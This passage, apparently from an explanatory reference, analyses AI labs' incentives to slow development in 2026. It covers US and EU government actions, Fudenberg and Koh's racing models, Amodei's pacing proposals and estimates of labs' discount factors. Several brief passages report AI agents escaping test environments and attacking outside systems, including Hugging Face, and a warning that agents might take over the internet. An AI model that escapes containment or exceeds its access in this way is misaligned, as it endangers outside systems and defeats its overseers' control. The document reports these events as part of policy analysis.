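Whichever court is right about the motive, Anthropic lost the business because it kept a safety restriction. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In the game, Anthropic received something like S, the payoff for holding back alone. But the dispute was about what customers may do with a model, not how thoroughly a lab tests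 it, so a lab that tested just as carefully but accepted the Pentagon's terms would not have been in this position.

### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign staff (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). Anthropic had no practical way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, and access returned the next day, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

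Some evidence suggests that the order was politically motivated. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it and wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). But the Pentagon did not issue the order, and there was a security reason for it, since Anthropic had announced in April that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at finding ways to hack software. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, attributed the withdrawal to security fears.

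The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later also counts against the idea that officials had singled Anthropic out. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of approved partners. By then, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the beginnings of an industry-wide policy. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. Officials did treat OpenAI more leniently, since they asked it to delay a launch but forced Anthropic to withdraw models that customers were already using.

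The June actions seem to have depended more on how capable the models were than on how careful or friendly the companies had been. A policy like that could encourage restraint, because a lead is worth less if the government holds back whichever model is furthest ahead. If cutting corners earned a payoff of 4.5 instead of 5, the minimum discount factor for cooperation would fall from 0.5 to 0.43.

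### Government access before release

An executive order of 2 June had already created a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine leading models before release, and stated that it created no mandatory licence. According to Just Security, the president could not have created one without a new law or an existing legal power, and the order relied on neither. The Commerce Department did have legal power over exports, and its use of that power ten days later gave labs a reason to volunteer. The Center for American Progress concluded that the order and the interventions that followed amounted to a licensing system.

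Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covered.

Outsiders can't tell whether the system rewards careful labs, and the labs may not be able to either. A lab has little reason to build a good record if it doesn't know whether officials will take it into account. The Center for American Progress also pointed out that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. A lab that believed this would do better to spend money on lobbying than on testing.

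### European enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

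A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that is roughly $2 billion, which the company could easily pay out of its reserves. Losing access to European customers would hurt a lab much more and is likelier to change its calculation.

Of these measures, the European investigations are the most closely tied to how safely companies behave, since they concern failures to contain AI systems. But the Commission learned of the failures because the companies reported them, so a lab that had the same accident and did not report it would not be under investigation.

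### When restraint raises the hazard

Anthropic described these risks to investors in its October prospectus, warning that its engagement with policymakers and its public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It warned of investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It also named licensing restrictions and action against its staff's visas (Rahman (2026), *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*), and said that its warnings about AI could be used as evidence against it in lawsuits (Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

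Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over any they leave out, so the passage is weak evidence of how likely such treatment is. But Anthropic told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify "more stringent requirements applicable to us compared to less transparent competitors", according to Lansing.

If restraint makes punishment more likely, a lab can have an incentive to cut corners. In the last row of the earlier table, a lab faces a 30% yearly chance of closure if it holds back and 10% if it cuts corners, so it cuts corners. If both chances were 30%, it would hold back. If the chance after cutting corners stays at 10%, the lab does better by cutting corners once the chance after holding back exceeds about 25%.

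Nothing that has happened to Anthropic comes close to that. The June order kept its two models off the market for 19 days, about 5% of a year. Suppose the government did this every year to labs that held back and never to labs that cut corners, and that a lab lost all its profit for those 19 days. R would fall from 3 to about 2.84, and the threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.54. Anthropic's investors had read the warnings and still valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion in November, so they can't have thought a permanent shutdown was likely.

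Political hostility may not last either. In February Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", but in September he had a private dinner with Amodei before meeting AI executives, according to Lansing. His term ends in January 2029. In the earlier calculations, a temporary drop in δ did much less harm than a permanent one, so a lab with enough money could wait for a friendlier administration.

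The greater danger may be that labs disclose less. Officials have reacted to what Anthropic said in public, what it disclosed and what it refused to sell, so a lab could avoid most of the trouble by testing its models just as thoroughly and saying nothing about it. But rivals and customers can respond only to what they know, so secrecy lengthens the response delay. In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, lengthening the delay from one year to eighteen months made restraint fail, even though no lab had become less patient.

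Requiring every lab to report the same things would remove much of the penalty for being open. California's 2025 transparency law, which Anthropic supported, took a step in that direction, and Amodei has proposed requiring labs to report serious safety incidents promptly. He also wanted any power to block a model to come with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it expected to keep campaigning for such rules, although they might slow its growth. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

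## When racing itself can end the game

A lab becomes less patient if a sale, a ban or a breakthrough may end the game no matter what the lab does now. But if the danger comes from the race itself, each lab can reduce it by slowing down, so a higher risk of disaster can make restraint easier to sustain, even among labs that care only about profit.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 in which racing itself can end the game. The later one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, appeared in September, less than two weeks after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

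### Two firms and a safety level

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to raise their capability, from zero (a pause) to a top speed of one. A safety level rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, and neither firm can speed it up. The safety level stands for progress in alignment research, or for how well institutions have prepared.

There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the rate stays the same or rises as the gap between capability and safety widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firm pauses, the risk lasts until safety catches up, because the firm still has a system that is too capable.

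A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Racing at top speed therefore raises its own profits at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β if both race.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety level. If they pace, meaning that they keep their capability exactly at the safety level as it rises, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. Each unit of present profit is then worth

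V_pace = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow faster but the danger increases. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an effective hazard, λₑ, which is the constant disaster rate that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the changing rate does. This gives

V_race = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λₑ).

### The two cut-offs

Pacing together is worth more than racing together if

λₑ > (1 − g)(α − β).

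The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from top speed to g. Below this cut-off, joint pacing can't last. A firm that races is sure of at least V_race, because its rival can't overtake it and can do no more to raise the danger or reduce its profits than race too. Both firms would rather race than pace together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps advancing. Its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, which is the upper cut-off for λₑ. Above this cut-off, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

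| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

These results cover strategies that depend only on present capability and safety, not on past behaviour. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a leader close enough to the safety level waits for it so that the two can pace together. A leader far above the safety level keeps racing, because a long wait would be costly and still dangerous. An agreement to pace may therefore come too late.

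Firms can also use the grim trigger. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this works whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. Firms don't need to be patient, because in this version rivals see a breach at once, so the response delay is zero and the effective discount factor is exp(0) = 1.

### An example in years

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard rises in proportion to the gap, and they chose the rate so that λₑ = 0.9.

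The unit of time is arbitrary, but if owners require a return of 15% a year, r = 3 makes one unit 20 years. At that scale, a racing firm raises its own profits by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 5%. The cut-offs are 2.5% and 5% a year, and λₑ is 4.5%. The disaster rate itself starts at zero and rises by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of racing, so the chance of a disaster reaches one half after about 13 years.

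Joint pacing is worth 8 years of present profit, and joint racing is worth 6.9. But if a firm is sure that its rival will race whatever happens, it does better to race too. Suppose one firm is at the safety level and leads the other by two years of racing. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after four years. The table shows the value to the leader.

| What happens | Value in years of present profit |
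|---|---|
| Leader waits, then both pace | 7.4 |
| Both race from the start | 6.9 |
| Leader waits, but the follower races on and the leader joins it | 6.8 |

The leader risks little by waiting, and it gains on average if it thinks the chance that the follower will pace after catching up is more than about one in six. This result depends on the danger being high. If λₑ were 3%, pacing together would still be better than racing together from a level start, but this leader would do better to race on for at least a while, because it would lose its lead by waiting.

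### Where patience comes in

In the basic two-lab game, the gain from cutting corners comes before the loss, but here a firm that races past the safety level gets the faster growth and the danger at the same time. If the disaster rate is the same at every gap above the safety level, λₑ equals that rate and neither cut-off depends on r, so firms that require a 10% annual return face the same cut-offs as firms that require 50%.

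Patience helps only if the danger grows as the race goes on. A patient firm gives more weight to the later, riskier years, which raises λₑ. The table recalculates the example for different required returns, keeping the cut-offs at 2.5% and 5%.

| Required return | Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.2% | Pacing only |
| 15% | 4.5% | Racing or pacing |
| 30% | 2.7% | Racing or pacing |
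| 40% | 2.1% | Racing only |

The outcome changes at required returns of about 12.5% and 32%. In Gormsen and Huber's data on listed companies, the average cost of capital is below 12.5% and the average required return is above it.

The chance that an event unrelated to the race will end the game adds to r. If the firms require a 15% return and also think there are even odds that such an event will end the game within two years, r is 0.50 and λₑ falls to 1.7%, so they race.

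Faster safety research can change the outcome too. If the safety level rose at three quarters of top speed instead of half, the cut-offs would fall to 1.25% and 2.5%. With a required return of 15%, λₑ would be 2.7%, above both cut-offs, and pacing would be the only outcome left.

Firms that can react to past behaviour might find arrangements other than pacing or racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms starting level at the safety level will race in every equilibrium if λₑ is below the lower cut-off and

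r + λₑ > (α² + β²) / (α − β).

In the example, the right-hand side is 25% a year, so the condition holds in the table's last row. The condition rules out schemes in which one firm pulls ahead. Such schemes can raise the firms' combined profits because a large lead is very profitable, but the profits come late, so impatient firms give them little weight.

Very patient firms can both earn more by taking turns to develop above the safety level than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show this for firms with r + λₑ below α, under a constant hazard between the cut-offs. In this case, patience supports cooperation that is riskier than pacing.

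### Progress that rivals cannot see

Labs use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 report on labs' internal AI agents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as evidence of the gap between internal and public models. In another version of their model, a firm's new capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only after a fixed lag.

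A firm that races secretly during the lag builds a permanent lead, since both firms move at top speed afterwards. If λₑ is below the lower cut-off, pacing can't be sustained however short the lag, and if λₑ is above the upper one, it can be sustained however long the lag. If λₑ is between the two and the hazard stays below the upper cut-off at every gap, pacing lasts only if the lag is shorter than some maximum.

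The maximum depends heavily on the danger. The table uses the example's other figures and assumes the disaster rate is constant above the safety level.

| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 2.6% | 4 months |
| 2.75% | 10 months |
| 3% | 21 months |
| 4.5% | 12 years |

Secrecy matters more when rivalry is fiercer. Suppose racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 100% a year and lowers its rival's at 90%, so that most of what one gains the other loses. With g = 1/2, the cut-offs are 5% and 50%, so the range in which the firms could pace but might race is much wider. If the disaster rate is 10% a year and owners require a 15% annual return, pacing lasts only if the lag is under about a year. In the original example, pacing would survive any lag once the disaster rate reached 5%.

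The assumption that a model creates no risk before release doesn't describe the labs well. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, in an incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. A lab that races in secret may therefore expose its rivals to a danger they don't know about and so can't respond to.

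### Evaluators inside the labs

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed the same thing as the first step of his plan and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

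So far, rivals learn only part of what the evaluators find. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

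As Anthropic's reason suggests, a lab that publishes details of its progress may help its rivals catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this risk because its firms can see how far a rival has got without learning how it got there. An evaluator could avoid the problem by reporting only whether a lab had kept to an agreed limit, but the labs have not yet agreed on one.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that labs could publish: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each lab divides its computing power. Publishing these would give rivals some warning that a lab was speeding up. Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to hide a breach.

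### When stopping is permanent

Visibility looks less favourable in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In its model, a firm can't adjust its speed and can only stop for good. The danger comes from advancing, not from having an advanced system, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the firms don't go past a certain level of capability in any equilibrium. At that level, a firm prefers to stop if its rival does, and it knows that the rival will see it stop and follow. If the rival finds out late, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and still faces the danger its rival creates.

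For a constant hazard λ above α, racing forever is an equilibrium if news of a stop arrives at a rate below

rα / (λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, that rate is 1/15, so endless racing is possible if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. If it takes less, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Doubling r lowers the limit to 7.5. Patience matters here even though the hazard is constant, because the firm that stops first makes a sacrifice now and benefits only when its rival notices. In the September model, by contrast, joint racing remains an equilibrium at any lag when the danger is between the cut-offs.

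*Racing to Ruin* also allows for a "crazy" type of rival that would never stop. With the same figures and an average delay of two units, firms always race if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, a rational firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems likely enough to keep racing. If each puts the chance that its rival is rational at 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

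These levels of trust are low because the disaster rate in the example is very high. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%, they can stop together when news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average. With faster news, each prefers to wait for the other, so both race. Cooperation becomes possible again only when news takes less than about 0.6 units, because stopping first is then worthwhile. Knowing slightly more about each other could therefore make things worse for labs that barely trust one another.

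A higher risk also makes restraint harder if the risk remains after the firms stop. In that case a firm stops when the proportional gain in profit from advancing a little further is at most

λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ is the permanent background risk and λ′ is how fast it rises with capability. If r = 0.1 and λ′ = 0.05, the limit is 0.25 when λ is 0.1, but only 0.10 when λ is 0.4. A firm that could raise its profits at a rate of 0.15 would stop in the safer world and race on in the more dangerous one, where it has less future left to protect.

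### The calls for pacing in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

By September, Amodei thought AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he warned that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the internet. He asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

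Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). But the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting evaluators. The second step, which includes limits on the speed of progress, would need coordination across the industry, and he noted that some forms of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

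Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that when the danger is between the two cut-offs, a lab would slow down if its rivals did, but not alone. The leaders' statements are weak evidence that they are in this position, because a lab that preferred to race could also endorse pacing, knowing that no agreement was close. Admitting evaluators is better evidence, because it makes a later breach easier to discover.

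Critics saw a commercial motive in Amodei's proposal. Trent wrote that the word "frontier" in it "functions like a moat", and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while its rival catches up, so pacing does not protect its lead. Amodei, however, argued that coordination would let labs do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that means freezing the labs' present positions, the labs that are behind have less reason to accept.

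Amodei also said he had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so they could have done little with the extra time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this means a g close to zero, and pacing would then mean standing still. Amodei now thinks that even a year or two would allow enough alignment research to reduce the risk greatly. His case depends on safety continuing to improve while capabilities slow down, as Fudenberg and Koh assume.

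In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. But he wanted legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He also wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily, and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

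Later that month OpenAI proposed a way to measure progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Labs could adopt common limits on loss and promise not to go below each one until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. This resembles the pacing strategy, with the limits standing for the safety level.

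On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to evolve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". A limit that rises as safety improves can still restrain a lab, unless it also rises whenever a lab reaches it.

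Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expected such a limit to push labs to do more of it. In the model's terms, rivals would see only part of a firm's progress.

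The exchange gave each company a better view of the other, though both had to give something up. Neither has committed to a specific limit, so neither can yet catch the other breaking one.

### Beyond two firms and lost profits

Fudenberg and Koh's September model has only two firms. If a third firm refused to pace, it would soon set the frontier, and the other two would give up profits without making anyone safer. This is why Amodei's plan ends with global coordination. Fudenberg and Koh suggest, however, that their results might also apply to two countries, such as the United States and China.

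The firms also know exactly what each level of capability will earn, and they always make a profit. Unlike OpenAI, they never have to persuade investors to fund another year. They agree about the danger too. If, in the example, one firm thought λₑ was 2% and the other thought it was 4%, the first would prefer racing to any joint slowdown, and the second, which would have paced with a willing partner, would have to race as well.

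In the model, labs care about disasters only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if labs also cared about harm to other people. Many disasters could hurt other people badly and still leave the labs in business. Suppose the disaster rate above the safety level is a constant 4.5% a year, and half of the disasters would not reduce the labs' profits. Labs that cared only about profit would act as if the rate were 2.25%, below the lower cut-off of 2.5%, and would race however patient they were.

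## Do the numbers put the labs below the threshold?

A lab can sustain restraint for selfish reasons only if its effective discount factor, δ, is at least as high as the threshold, δ*. Taking logarithms of exp(−(r + h − γ)Δ) ≥ δ* turns that condition into a sum:

(r + h − γ)Δ ≤ ln(1/δ*).

The left-hand side is the total rate at which a later loss is discounted, for all reasons, multiplied by the response delay. The right-hand side is 0.69 in the basic game, where δ* is 0.5, but only 0.105 if a short lead is valuable enough to raise δ* to 0.9.

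The estimates below are this reference's calculations. No lab has published a discount factor, and several inputs are guesses, so each has a low, a middle and a high value. The estimates cover three kinds of lab: one that burns cash and depends on new funding (most like OpenAI), one with large reserves and founders in control (most like Anthropic), and one inside a profitable parent company (most like Google DeepMind). The hazard leaves out disasters that the race causes, because a lab can make those less likely by slowing down.

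### Choosing the inputs

**Required return.** For the cash-burning lab, the three values are 11.5%, 15.7% and 20% a year, or 0.11, 0.15 and 0.18 as continuous rates. Gormsen and Huber found that the average internal rate at listed companies was 11.5% when the forecast included all head-office costs and 15.7% when it didn't. A venture fund earns 20% a year if it triples its money in six years.

Founders can accept a lower return than investors would, so the low discount rate for the founder-controlled lab is 5%. Its middle and high rates are 11.5% and 15.7%. The lab inside a parent company has the same middle and high rates, but its low rate is 8.4%, the average cost of capital.

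**Loss of funding.** OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its cash at the start of 2026 and the money it raised in March total $162 billion, so it would enter 2028 with $77 billion, or $42 billion without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. In July OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If that total still holds, it will burn about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, and the money will run out between late summer 2028 and early 2029.

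A two-year runway is therefore a reasonable round figure. It is harder to say how likely OpenAI is to fail when it next needs money. It has given investors more time to join its current $20 billion round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Those facts suggest that OpenAI can still raise money, but at a higher cost. A 10%, 25% or 50% chance of failure every two years gives a yearly hazard of 0.05, 0.14 or 0.35.

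Mowshowitz calculated that by late October Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. Its listing in November raised more than $100 billion more. Its reserves and present revenue should cover its computing commitments until the end of 2030. If the chance that it fails then is zero, 10% or 25%, the hazard is 0, 0.03 or 0.07 a year. Labs owned by a larger company run out of money less easily, but the parent can close them. If the chance of that within ten years is zero, 20% or 50%, the hazard is 0, 0.02 or 0.07 a year.

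**Breakthrough.** All three labs get the same values, which are 0.03 for a median forecast of twenty years, 0.14 for five and 0.35 for two. This treats the arrival of advanced AI as the end of the game, which is a harsh assumption because customers may well remember afterwards how each lab behaved.

For **sale, seizure or ban**, the low value of 0.01 corresponds to a sale to a well-informed buyer, and the high value of 0.18 corresponds to a 30% chance that a ban will close every lab within two years. The middle value of 0.05 is a guess.

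**Growth of stakes.** Dina reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027. Such growth can't last, and if the labs know when it will end, restraint unravels from that date. The table therefore includes only growth that could continue indefinitely, at 0, 0.03 or 0.05 a year.

The response delay is the least certain input, because nobody has measured how long rivals and customers take to punish a careless lab. The Character.AI case gives some idea of the slow end. A mother sued almost eight months after her son's death, and the defendants agreed to settle nearly two years after it. Rivals who can see a hasty release might respond within a few months. The calculation uses delays of three months, one year and two years.

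| Input (low / middle / high) | Cash-burning lab | Founder-controlled lab with reserves | Lab inside a profitable parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return, r | 0.11 / 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.15 |
| Loss of funding, or closure by the parent | 0.05 / 0.14 / 0.35 | 0 / 0.03 / 0.07 | 0 / 0.02 / 0.07 |
| Breakthrough | 0.03 / 0.14 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.14 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.14 / 0.35 |
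| Sale, seizure or ban | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.18 |
| Total hazard, h | 0.09 / 0.33 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.04 / 0.21 / 0.60 |
| Growth of stakes, γ | 0 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Response delay in years, Δ | 0.25 / 1 / 2 | 0.25 / 1 / 2 | 0.25 / 1 / 2 |

### The result

The "patient" rows below combine the low values of r, h and Δ with the high value of γ. The "impatient" rows do the reverse.

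| Lab | (r + h − γ) × Δ | Total | δ | Restraint possible at δ* = 0.5? | At δ* = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-burning, patient | (0.11 + 0.09 − 0.05) × 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| Cash-burning, middle | (0.15 + 0.33 − 0.03) × 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | Yes | No |
| Cash-burning, impatient | (0.18 + 0.88 − 0) × 2 | 2.12 | 0.12 | No | No |
| Founder-controlled, patient | (0.05 + 0.04 − 0.05) × 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
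| Founder-controlled, middle | (0.11 + 0.22 − 0.03) × 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| Founder-controlled, impatient | (0.15 + 0.60 − 0) × 2 | 1.50 | 0.22 | No | No |
| Inside a parent, patient | (0.08 + 0.04 − 0.05) × 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| Inside a parent, middle | (0.11 + 0.21 − 0.03) × 1 | 0.29 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Inside a parent, impatient | (0.15 + 0.60 − 0) × 2 | 1.50 | 0.22 | No | No |

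At the middle values, all three labs are patient enough for restraint in the basic game, but none is patient enough if δ* is 0.9. The extreme rows are much less likely, because all the inputs would have to be at their most favourable values at once, or all at their least favourable.

The middle estimates put the labs below the threshold only if cutting corners is very profitable. With R = 3 and P = 1, the cash-burning lab falls below it once T exceeds about 6.5, a little more than twice the profit from joint restraint. For the other two labs, T has to reach 8.7 and 8.9, almost three times that profit. The difference comes mostly from the cash-burning lab's funding risk, without which its total would be 0.31, about the same as theirs.

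### Which input matters most

We can compare the inputs by starting from the middle row for each lab and changing one input at a time to its low or high value. With three labs, two thresholds and two alternative values, there are twelve cases in which each input could change the verdict.

Varying the response delay changes three verdicts. A two-year delay puts the cash-burning lab below the threshold of 0.5, and a three-month delay puts both of the other labs above 0.9. Varying the hazard changes one verdict, by putting the cash-burning lab below 0.5. Raising the hazard to 0.60 brings the other two labs to a total of 0.68, just within the limit of 0.69. Varying the required return or the growth of stakes changes no verdicts.

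This count depends on the ranges, and the range for the delay is wide. It is fairer to compare how far each input would have to move, with the others at their middle values, before restraint failed in the basic game.

| Input | Cash-burning lab | Founder-controlled lab | Lab inside a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return | 48% a year | 65% a year | 67% a year |
| Hazard | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
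| Response delay | 18 months | 28 months | 29 months |

No ordinary investor expects an average return of 48% a year. A hazard of 0.57 means a 43% chance each year that the lab's conduct will stop mattering. A response that takes eighteen months is much easier to imagine, especially if the corner-cutting happens in private.

The response delay matters even more when a lead is valuable. At δ* = 0.9, rivals and customers would have to respond to the cash-burning lab within about twelve weeks, and to the others within about four months. With a one-year delay, the cash-burning lab would fall below the threshold even if its owners required no return.

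Fast growth could make it easier for labs to cooperate. OpenAI's revenue forecasts imply a roughly tenfold increase from 2026 to 2030, or 0.58 a year. Suppose the profits at stake grow as fast, and the boom could end at any time but lasts four years on average. The chance of its ending then adds 0.25 to the hazard, so the cash-burning lab's yearly total is 0.15 + 0.33 + 0.25 − 0.58 = 0.15. At δ* = 0.9, that lab could hold back if the response came within about eight months. But these are revenue forecasts, and profits may not grow as fast.

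### Counting the same risk twice

The sums above are wrong if two inputs include the same event, and this mistake is easiest to make with venture returns. According to the investment firm Industry Ventures, most venture investors seek about 30% a year on their successful investments to make up for the many that fail. That is a continuous rate of 0.26. An early-stage fund that wants ten times its money in six years needs a continuous rate of 0.38.

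The 0.38 already allows for companies that run out of money, so if it goes into the cash-burning lab's middle row, the 0.14 for loss of funding should come out. Assuming no growth, the total is then 0.38 + 0.19 = 0.57, and restraint is possible. Leaving the 0.14 in counts the same risk twice and raises the total to 0.71, at which restraint seems to fail.

The hazards can also overlap, as when a leader counts both a decisive breakthrough and a ban that the breakthrough would provoke.

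Other risks are unlikely to be high together. If investors came to believe that advanced AI was two years away, they would probably be eager to fund a leading lab. If they refused, the most likely reason would be that progress had disappointed them. Yet the impatient row for the cash-burning lab assumes an even chance of a funding failure within two years and an even chance of a breakthrough in the same period. Removing the funding failure and the ban lowers the total to (0.18 + 0.35) × 2 = 1.06, which is half the original but still too high for restraint. Restraint would need a response within about fifteen months.

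### The stricter threshold

A lab that passes the threshold can hold back without losing by it, provided it is sure that its rival will hold back too. Economists who study cooperation in the laboratory often use a stricter test called risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either of two strategies. Here the two are the grim trigger, which holds back until someone cuts corners, and cutting corners in every period. The grim trigger is risk-dominant if

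δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S).

In the labs' game, where S is −1, this threshold is (5 − 3 + 1 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.67. At that δ, a lab playing grim trigger earns 9 against another grim-trigger lab and 1 against a corner-cutter. A corner-cutter earns 7 and 3, so both strategies average 5 across the two opponents.

The limit on the total (r + h − γ)Δ falls from 0.69 to 0.41. The cash-burning lab's middle total of 0.45 is above that limit, while the other two labs, at about 0.30, are still below it. The cash-burning lab should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same, while the other two need only about 35%. If the payoff from holding back alone were lower, with S at −5, the risk-dominance threshold would be 0.8 and all three labs would fall short of it at their middle values.

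Dal Bó and Fréchette tested both thresholds on pooled data from 15 earlier papers on the prisoner's dilemma. The data cover 2,415 participants, who made 157,170 choices in 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Everyone played several repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, and could see what their partner had done. The table shows how many cooperated in the opening round.

| Position of δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
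|---|---|---|---|
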